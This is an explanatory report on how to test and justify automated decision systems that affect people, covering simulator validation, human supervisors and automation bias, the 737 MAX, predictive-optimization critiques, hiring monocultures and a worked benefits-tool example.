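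A claim about how often an agent succeeds requires the most evidence, because the simulator has to match the real success rate. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every area of use and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same with people. They should also keep the human conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to judge it.

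That smaller set still has to be large enough. With 100 independent conversations, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about ten percentage points either way, and with 400 it is about five. A hundred conversations spread over five groups of users would not reliably reveal a gap like the one Seshadri and colleagues found between dialects.

The people in the comparison should resemble the eventual users and, where possible, have a real stake in the outcome. Otherwise, the simulated people may behave like volunteers who are acting but still differ from customers. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients differed even from people playing a part. If developers use the simulator to compare two versions of a system, they should also check that the simulated people keep the same background in both.

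A successful comparison with real users can become outdated. Developers who repeatedly adjust an agent to score well with the same simulated users will eventually exploit whatever is unrealistic about them, and a new agent may lead conversations into situations that the original comparison didn't cover. Developers therefore need new conversations with real people after major changes to the agent. They also need them after replacing the model that simulates the users, since that change alone moved the score by almost nine points in the τ-bench experiment.

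## Does a human supervisor catch the system's mistakes?

Some mistakes will get past any test, so organisations often rely on a human supervisor to catch them. This adds a second behavioural model, the designers' guess about how the supervisor will behave. Uber guessed wrongly about its operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone, and Boeing about trained airline pilots who were trying hard to control their planes.

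### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the plane was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor reported too steep an angle. It then pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the sensor still reported a steep angle. To prevent MCAS from moving it again, they had to use two separate cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

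A single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor fault, killing 157.

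When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, take "immediate action" to counter it and follow a memorised procedure that included the cutout switches. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the design were. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and the passages that the NTSB quotes do not specify how many seconds "immediate" meant.

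Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also activated a device that shakes the control column when the plane is close to stalling, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered most, instead of having a single problem to recognise like the pilots in the simulator.

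The pilots in the accidents did react, and the Ethiopian captain began to counter the first push about three seconds after it ended. But Boeing had wrongly assumed that crews would quickly identify the cause and choose the right procedure. A different crew had managed this on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, but only after several pushes. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the plane still tended to pitch down. Flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected shortly before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

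The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers that rely on pilots to respond immediately and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany it. Where pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training to limit the harm. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop and require methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to set standards for displays that direct crews to the most urgent action. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. HeraldNet's *Safety board* reports a further suggestion that tests include ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

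### Accepting the wrong answer

Supervisors can also fail when they have plenty of time and no alarms to distract them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

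Doctors who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to measure how often people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one after seeing a system's output. Researchers record each person's judgement before and after they see the output.

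Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' ratings were correct in the following shares of cases:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
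|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to check carefully. Results from online workers may therefore overstate how prone professionals are to this bias, but the mammogram experiment shows that professionals have it too.

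### Watching for something that rarely happens

A supervisor who would recognise a mistake may still not be paying attention when it happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Mackworth found that people watching a simulated radar display began detecting fewer signals within the first half hour, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of research that followed and explains that people may become worse at telling a signal from the background, less willing to report one, or both.

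In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers monitor a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the plane's speed, altitude, heading or flaps, and the volunteers judged whether the change followed a rule. They responded more slowly after longer waits, but the estimated difference between the shortest and longest waits was only about a quarter of a second. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests falling alertness, but they did not clearly become slower or less accurate.

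When the volunteers responded to a change, they were right 90% of the time, but they gave no response to about a tenth of the changes. Those omissions matter because a supervisor who doesn't notice a change can't intervene. The volunteers' waits were also short, whereas someone supervising a reliable system may wait weeks before it needs help.

Rare events are easy to miss even without long waits. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked at images of white blood cells and decided which were cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion. Miss rates were lower when cancerous cells were more common. Taking a majority vote among several students slightly raised the miss rate, because each student was more likely to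 miss a cancerous cell than to find it.

These students were not supervising a machine, but the supervisor of an accurate system has the same difficulty because the system's errors are rare. Improving the system could therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### Ben Green's objection and the reply

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies depend on. The policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a faulty system by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the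 agency or the company that sold the system. Green doubts that better oversight alone would solve this, and wants agencies to test whether oversight works before they adopt a system.

Working conditions add to the problem. Green notes in Hindi (2025), *Green*, that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies that oversight can work if the supervisor meets four conditions:

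- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or prevent the harm.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the system, the situation and the likely effects of stepping in.
- **Self-control:** they can direct their own attention and actions.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

How much power and knowledge a supervisor needs depends on the task. The conditions also help explain past failures. The 737 MAX crews had switches that could disconnect the motor, but the warnings did not make clear what was wrong. Officials who accepted Robodebt's results had evidence that its calculations were unreliable but lacked the will to act on it.

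Oversight can also combine people who judge individual cases with people who monitor the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes and scores job interviews but makes more transcription errors for some applicants. An interviewer can ignore a score that looks wrong, while separate staff watch for problems across the system and can switch the scoring off. This partly answers Green, because those staff can look for a pattern of unfair scores that may not be visible in any single interview.

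### Evidence for the conditions

Green and his critics agree that it matters whether oversight works in practice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who each used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code was correct. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

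Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking supervisors whether they are sure is a poor way to detect missed mistakes.

Time and knowledge both seem to matter. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself. Beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so knowing the work may matter more for supervisors than knowing the tool. Making corrections easy should also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when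 doing so took extra effort.

The evidence on supervisors' authority is less direct. In a drone experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that supervisors without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less responsible for causing a crash. This supports giving supervisors real control, but it doesn't show that they would then catch more errors.

Feedback may help, but its effects can fade quickly. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed. Participants then fixed 51.4% of hidden defects, up from 27.8%, though practice may explain some of the increase. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success can make people less careful again.

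Feedback can also change which mistakes people make. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Some participants received feedback on a set of images with the same proportion of cancerous cases, and others on a set where half were cancerous. The balanced feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. An organisation might want that change when screening for cancer, but not when each false alarm stops a factory.

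The reply to Green is therefore right that conditions affect how well people supervise. But even the advanced programmers left more than 40% of hidden defects in place, which supports Green's view that an agency should not count a supervisor as a safeguard without testing.

### Testing the supervisor and the system together

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a supervisor has training and a stop button. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this with measuring whether oversight works. The most direct way to measure this is to insert known errors into the system's output and see what the supervisor does. In one such study, by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

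The share of errors caught is not enough by itself, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch them all. Testers also need to count the correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrules. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the supervisor catches and fixes, and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule:

error rate with supervisor = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

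The supervisor reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. Suppose a supervisor catches 40% of errors. The table shows the value of w at which they start to add more errors than they remove:

| System's error rate | Highest tolerable share of correct outputs overruled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

With a very accurate system, even a slightly overcautious supervisor can make the results worse. This calculation treats missing an error and overruling a correct output as equally serious. If the first could kill someone and the second only causes a delay, a much higher rate of overruling may be acceptable.

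Testers should also measure how long the supervisor takes to notice an error, choose a response and carry it out. They should compare the slowest responses, not just the average, with the time available before harm occurs. A supervisor who has four seconds to respond and takes three on average could still be too late in 10% of emergencies.

The inserted errors should resemble real failures, including any alarms and confusing readings that would come with them. Boeing's simulator tests left these out. The errors should also vary, because some are much easier to find than others. In the coding experiment, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. The test should use the people who will do the job, with their normal caseload, and should run towards the end of a shift as well as at the start.

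A test that inserts errors too often can make supervisors look better than they are, because people find common things more easily than rare ones. But if the system is wrong 1% of the time, a realistic test needs about 10,000 outputs to include 100 errors. Testers can spread the inserted errors through several months of ordinary work, provided that someone removes any the supervisor misses before they affect anyone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends both inserting errors this way and tracking how long reviews take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, supervisors may have stopped checking carefully.

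## When is it justified to deploy a system that is known to misjudge people?

Tests and supervisors both miss some mistakes, so an organisation has to decide whether to use a system it knows will misjudge some people. The decision depends partly on what would happen without the system, because the usual alternative is a person who also makes mistakes.

### The case for using a flawed system

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records of hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City to test whether software could choose better. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, then simulated a rule that jailed the riskiest first.

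Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, quotes the main results, in which "crime" means failing to appear in court. If the rule jailed as many people as the judges had, it would reduce crime by up to 24.7%. If it allowed as much crime as before, it would jail up to 41.9% fewer people. It could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The gains are simulated and rest on several assumptions. Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. This makes the software look too good if judges saw signs in court that a defendant was dangerous and the records leave those signs out. The researchers checked for this by comparing strict and lenient judges, which works only if both received similar cases. The simulation also assumes that judges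 would follow the software's ranking.

Judges often overrule such software. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In the trial that Ben-Michael and Greiner analysed, however, replacing the judge with a risk score made decisions about cash bail less accurate. Whether software beats judges therefore seems to depend on the court, the tool and the outcome that researchers measure.

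Delay also allows preventable injuries when a system is already safer than people, as Waymo's cars appear to be. Suppose a different system would prevent 20 injuries a month if its developers released it now, and 25 a month if they spent another year improving it. Waiting would allow 240 injuries that the system could have prevented, and the better version, preventing 5 more a month, would need four years to make up for them. But if the unimproved system would cause 20 injuries a month, the same delay would prevent 240. The strength of the case against waiting therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the system already reduces injuries.

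### Seven objections to "predictive optimization"

The best-known case against such systems is by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Their target is software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. This covers bail scores and many hiring tools but not Robodebt, which applied a fixed calculation to past income. They make seven objections:

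- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because a student who is leaving college to move to another city will gain little from extra tutoring.
- Developers can rarely measure what they care about, so one health program used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system judges, as when courts used a risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data.
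- Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately for individuals, with or without machine learning.
- When an outcome is more common in one group than another, no technical adjustment can make the system fair by every reasonable measure.
- A proper system of explanations and appeals needs staff, which uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system, and a proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect the kidneys they had.

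Wang and colleagues looked for these flaws in eight widely used applications, including COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and a program that scores families' risk of child maltreatment. They report at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of flaw and application, though in many cases the evidence comes from a similar product or from their own reasoning. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them before use.

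One argument for deploying such a system is that the alternatives have the same flaws. A caseworker also relies on proxies and can't see the future, and applicants learn what to tell her. Written rules are often crude, and governments seldom test whether they work. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that simple formulas, which people can follow and debate, often predict about as well as machine learning. For example, a formula based on age and prior convictions matched COMPAS. The flaws of caseworkers and written rules show that prediction is not uniquely bad, but they don't justify using a complex model where a simple formula predicts about as well.

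Another reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, since carrying it won't change the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in earlier work that many policy problems are like this, and gave the example of hip and knee replacements. Patients who die within a year of surgery endure a painful recovery for little benefit. If American hospitals gave the riskiest 10% of these operations to healthier patients instead, they would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

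Wang and colleagues object that about 80% of the postponements would be mistakes. The harm is smaller than this figure suggests, because the operations would go to other patients who also needed them. Their stronger objection is that the model predicts who will die, not who will benefit. A patient in severe pain might reasonably accept a higher risk of death, and the model cannot take that preference into account.

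*Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) offers a more constructive answer, which is to design and test the whole intervention instead of the prediction alone. For bail, that would mean comparing the software with other ways to help defendants appear in court, as well as with the judge's present choices. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances. Narayanan makes a similar point about welfare, where theoretical work by Perdomo shows that spending money on helping more people can sometimes do more good than spending it on better predictions of who needs help most.

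The objections do not rule out every use. Wang and colleagues see little harm in a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday. They demand more justification when the consequences are severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the system imposes a burden such as jail instead of offering an opportunity. They say a system may also be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. The objections still support a strong argument about who should have to provide the evidence.

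### How often a flag has to be right

Part of that evidence is whether a flag is reliable enough for the action it triggers. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, F the cost of acting on a false positive, and M the cost of leaving a true case alone. Acting on the flag has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm only when the flag is wrong. Ignoring the flag has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is worthwhile if:

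(1 − p) × F < p × M

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed case, the threshold for acting on flags is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90% correct. Suppose an agency has 100 flags, of which 85 are right. Count each missed case as one unit of harm. Accusing everyone flagged produces 15 false accusations, or 15 × 9 = 135 units of harm. Accusing nobody misses 85 cases, or 85 units, so the agency would do less harm by ignoring the flags.

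The same flag can justify a milder action:

| Action | Cost of a false positive, if a missed case costs 1 | Flag must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | 0.1 | 9% of the time |
| Delay a payment briefly | 1 | 50% of the time |
| Accuse someone of fraud | 9 | 90% of the time |

The figures here are invented, but they would justify only the first action for the fraud detector in the earlier example, which has a precision of about 25%. For the hip and knee operations, 21% of the flags would be correct. If hospitals considered only the flagged patients, a futile operation would have to be at least 3.7 times as bad as an unnecessary postponement to justify the policy.

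The probability that a flag is correct has to reach the threshold for the person in question, not just on average. If half the flags are right 99% of the time and the other half 81%, the average is 90%, but accusing people in the second half would do more harm than good. The formula assumes that acting on a correct flag prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share s, the threshold rises to F / (F + s × M). With s at one half, the threshold in the false accusation example is about 95%.

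The hardest part is deciding how harmful each kind of error is. The New York study held either crime or jailing constant, so it didn't require this judgment. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of particular crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify such people.

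Hypothetical choices may not reflect real suffering, and a different survey might give a different threshold. But the result is compatible with the New York study, because software could be better than judges at choosing whom to jail even if most of the people it chose fell below the threshold for jailing anyone.

### Harms that an error rate leaves out

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, about 23% of good borrowers will be refused at least once, but only about one in three million will be refused by all five. If all five lenders use the same model, they will all refuse the same 5%. Each lender's error rate is 5% in both cases, so auditing any one of them would not reveal the difference.

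*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in real decisions. It used data on about 3.4 million people who applied for jobs with 156 employers, all of which used software from pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, a model compared their play with that of current employees and either recommended them or did not. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

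Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, about one in 6,000 people would have been rejected from all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this and still found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

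Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the jobs they wanted, and the researchers did not test whether the games predict performance at work. When they ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants would need to try for about 25 positions to reduce the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

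The same data show how an average can hide unequal treatment. American regulators generally look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates.

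Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared software excludes more people from work. Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates. If both rank the candidates identically, the first firm takes the favourite and the second takes the runner-up. One person is left without a job, as would happen if the firms ranked them differently, because sharing an algorithm can change who misses out but not the number of jobs.

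This answer is good when the number of places is fixed, but weaker for loans or fraud checks, where one institution's refusal need not create a place for someone else. It also doesn't address whether the same people miss out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of information a more serious problem, because firms with different methods can correct each other's blind spots and try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one firm using it alone.

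One clear advantage of shared software is that a developer can correct a mistake everywhere at once, but only after someone finds it. Wang and colleagues describe a fault that produced wrong risk scores in the child maltreatment tool. The families could not challenge the scores because they did not know about the fault.

Error rates also don't measure how well people can cope with an error. The maltreatment tool draws on records of public services, so it has more information about a poor family that uses a public clinic than about a richer one that pays for private therapy. Narayanan notes that employers use automated games and video interviews mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. An audit that compares racial groups within one system will not detect this unequal burden, because everyone in the comparison has to take the test.

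### Why organisations deploy despite warnings

The simplest reason to deploy such a system is to save money. One lender that Wang and colleagues examined advertises that software makes more than 75% of its loan decisions without human involvement, and the provider of a life insurance product promises human review of fewer than 5% of applications. Organisations then have a reason to resist appeals, because every appeal uses staff time they hoped to save. The Australian government expected large savings from the budget package that included Robodebt, and went ahead despite warnings from its own officials.

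Buyers also rely on vendors' claims that they cannot easily check. In 2017 Epic, an American health software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company said the tool had a 76% to 83% chance of rating a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it. Researchers who tested it in 2021 put the figure at 63%.

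*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* explains one cause of the gap. The tool's inputs included whether a patient had received antibiotics, so its test results counted cases that doctors had already diagnosed as correct predictions. In use, 88% of its alerts were false alarms. That rate might be tolerable if each alert led only to a quick check and a missed case could be fatal, but hospitals could not judge this from inflated figures.

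Vendors often promise full automation and then, when something goes wrong, point out that a person was supposed to make the final decision. Officials in Toronto gave the same defence of software that predicted when beaches were safe for swimming. Its developer claimed over 90% accuracy, yet beaches stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe. The officials did not say how often staff had overruled the software.

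Software can also protect the people who use it from blame. Albright compared bail decisions made by judges with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, which fits the idea that judges feared less blame if a released defendant offended. Election pressure can also push judges towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to normal, and misconduct before trial had hardly changed.

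These studies concern individual judges, and the motives of organisations are harder to establish. Narayanan suggests that many employers do not care whether hiring software works, because their old interviews did not work well either. The software is cheaper, and a bias audit gives them a legal defence. This hypothesis would explain why vendors advertise tests for bias but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent tests of whether their products predict job performance.

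### Mistakes that people can see and undo

A high error rate is easier to justify if someone will notice each error soon and can put it right. These two conditions do not always occur together:

| Use | Would anyone notice a mistake? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telephoning older people about falls | Yes, if the call was unnecessary | Yes, by ending the call |
| Driving a car | Yes, if it hits someone | Not if the injury is serious |
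| Sending fraud debt notices | The recipient may, if the letter arrives | Partly, because a refund does not repair every loss |
| Screening job applications | Often not, because the employer never sees the rejected person work | Only if someone reviews the application in time |
| Jailing defendants before trial | No, because nobody can see what they would have done | No |

The first use can begin with a fairly crude model, provided that the authority does not assume that people it never calls are safe. Driving needs far more evidence before deployment, but a company can count its crashes and stop if there are too many. Hiring and bail are difficult because a system could misjudge people for years without its false positives appearing in the records.

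Noticing a mistake also helps only if the organisation can stop using the system. Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one, and Amsterdam ended its fraud pilot within months, but the Dutch childcare benefits system stayed in use for more than six years. People had reviewed every case before the software was introduced, but afterwards nobody could overrule it, and many of the accused could not find out that the data about them were wrong. An agency that dismisses its reviewers saves money at first, but it has to hire and train new ones before it can switch the software off.

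## What should be shown before deployment, and how much of it does the law require?

An agency that may not be able to switch its software off quickly needs good evidence before it switches the software on. The cases described so far suggest eight requirements:

1. a written list of what the system assumes about people
2. a comparison with a simple rule and with current practice
3. an estimate of how predictable the behaviour is
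4. trials with the people affected, including those who break the assumptions
5. validation of any simulator against real people
6. a test of the human supervisor
7. shadow mode and staged release, with stopping rules fixed in advance
8. monitoring, appeal and repair after release

The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a mistake can do and how easily someone can undo it. A council could meet most of these requirements in a few weeks for a program that only suggests whom to telephone about falls. A system that can take away someone's income needs much more evidence.

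### Safety cases

Developers of driverless cars can already organise this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires one. Developers must state their claims, explain why the evidence supports them and have the argument independently assessed. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe specific road tests.

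Another standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. Uber's car in Tempe is an example, because its software worked as designed. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers then reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. They cannot prove they have found every hazard, so they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

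A safety case depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and they usually want to deploy the system. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever the assessment leaves room for discretion. Setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results removes some of that discretion. Caetano and colleagues also advise organisations to ask whether they should use AI for a task before asking how to use it.

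### An invented benefits tool

Suppose a welfare agency receives 20,000 benefit claims a month, and 5% of them contain a significant overpayment. The agency wants a tool that flags 8% of claims for review. A caseworker checks each flagged claim and may ask the claimant for a document, but payments continue in the meantime. If the caseworker confirms an overpayment, the agency demands the money back.

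If the agency weighs the harms as in the earlier table of costs, a flag must be right more than 9% of the time to justify a review and more than 90% of the time to justify a repayment demand.

### Writing down the assumptions

The developers begin by listing what has to be true of people for the tool to work, who might be an exception and how to check:

| Assumption | Who might break it | Check |
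|---|---|---|
| A gap between reported and recorded income means an overpayment | People whose employers file late | Compare 500 gaps with payslips |
| Last month's income is a guide to this month's | Seasonal and casual workers | Measure accuracy for them separately |
| People who receive a letter will reply | People who have moved, are ill or cannot read it | Send real letters and count replies |
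| Caseworkers will question a flag | Caseworkers with too many claims | Insert wrong flags |
| Claimants will report income as they did before | People who learn what triggers a flag | Compare reports before and after release |

The list also has to define what the tool predicts. Caetano and colleagues point out that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as software requires, and that software can't fill the gap with common sense. The definition should be something two reviewers can check, such as "overpaid by more than €50 a month" rather than "suspicious".

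Caseworkers and claimants should try to add to the list, because they know about exceptions developers have never seen. If an assumption is false for an identifiable group, and the agency has no other way to treat that group fairly, the agency should stop. For example, if 200 of the 500 income gaps came from employers filing late, the agency could still use a gap as a reason to ask a question, but not as proof of an overpayment.

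### A simple rule to beat

The agency then compares the tool with cheaper ways of choosing claims. The simple rule here is to review the 8% of claims with the largest gap between reported and recorded income. For every 10,000 claims, each method selects 800:

| Method | Overpayments found | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40 | 760 |
| Caseworkers' choice | 120 | 680 |
| Simple rule | 160 | 640 |
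| Tool, tested on old records | 272 | 528 |

If the agency compared the tool only with its caseworkers, it would credit the tool with an improvement that the simple rule could partly provide. The agency requires the tool's precision to be at least five percentage points higher than the rule's, and the difference to be too large to attribute to chance. It asks for a margin because a complex tool costs more to maintain and its decisions are harder to explain to claimants.

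The tool's 34% precision on old records is provisional because those records contain outcomes mainly for claims that caseworkers chose to review. The agency needs to repeat the comparison on new claims.

### How accurate any tool could be

Before paying for a better model, the agency should find out how much better a model could be. For example, two experienced reviewers could judge the same 300 claims separately. If they disagree about 60 of them, the tool is learning from unreliable labels, and the agency should first decide what counts as an overpayment.

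Another check is to group past claims that look the same in the records. Suppose 35% of the claims in one group contained an overpayment. If the tool flags that group, about 35% of those flags will be right, unless the agency collects new evidence, such as a payslip.

The developers can also train the tool on a quarter, a half and then all of the records. If its precision rises from 32% to 33.5% and then 34%, more records of the same kind will probably raise it only slightly.

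These results limit what the agency can do with a flag. If no group of claims comes close to 90%, the agency should not send repayment demands automatically, but it can still use flags to choose which claims to review.

### Trials with claimants

Records cannot show whether people will understand a letter or reply to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made field testing one of three levels in ARIA, an evaluation programme it launched in 2024. In field testing, people use the system much as they would in everyday life, and researchers study the effects. The other levels are model testing, which checks what a system can do, and red teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave.

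The agency can run a field test before the tool is ready, because caseworkers already write to claimants for documents. It sends the new letter to 50 people in each of four groups: those with irregular earnings, those who recently moved, those who need help with reading, and everyone else. Nobody loses money for not replying. The letter passes if at least 45 people in every group send the document or reach staff within three weeks.

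A group of 50 is large enough to reveal serious problems. If 95% of a group could deal with the letter, it would pass about 96% of the time, but if only 80% could, it would pass about 5% of the time. With a response rate of 40%, as in Robodebt's pilots, only about 20 of the 50 would reply.

If only 38 of the 50 people who had recently moved replied, the agency would have to find another way to reach such people before letting a flag affect them. It should not average the four groups' results, because good results from claimants with stable addresses would hide the failure to reach recent movers.

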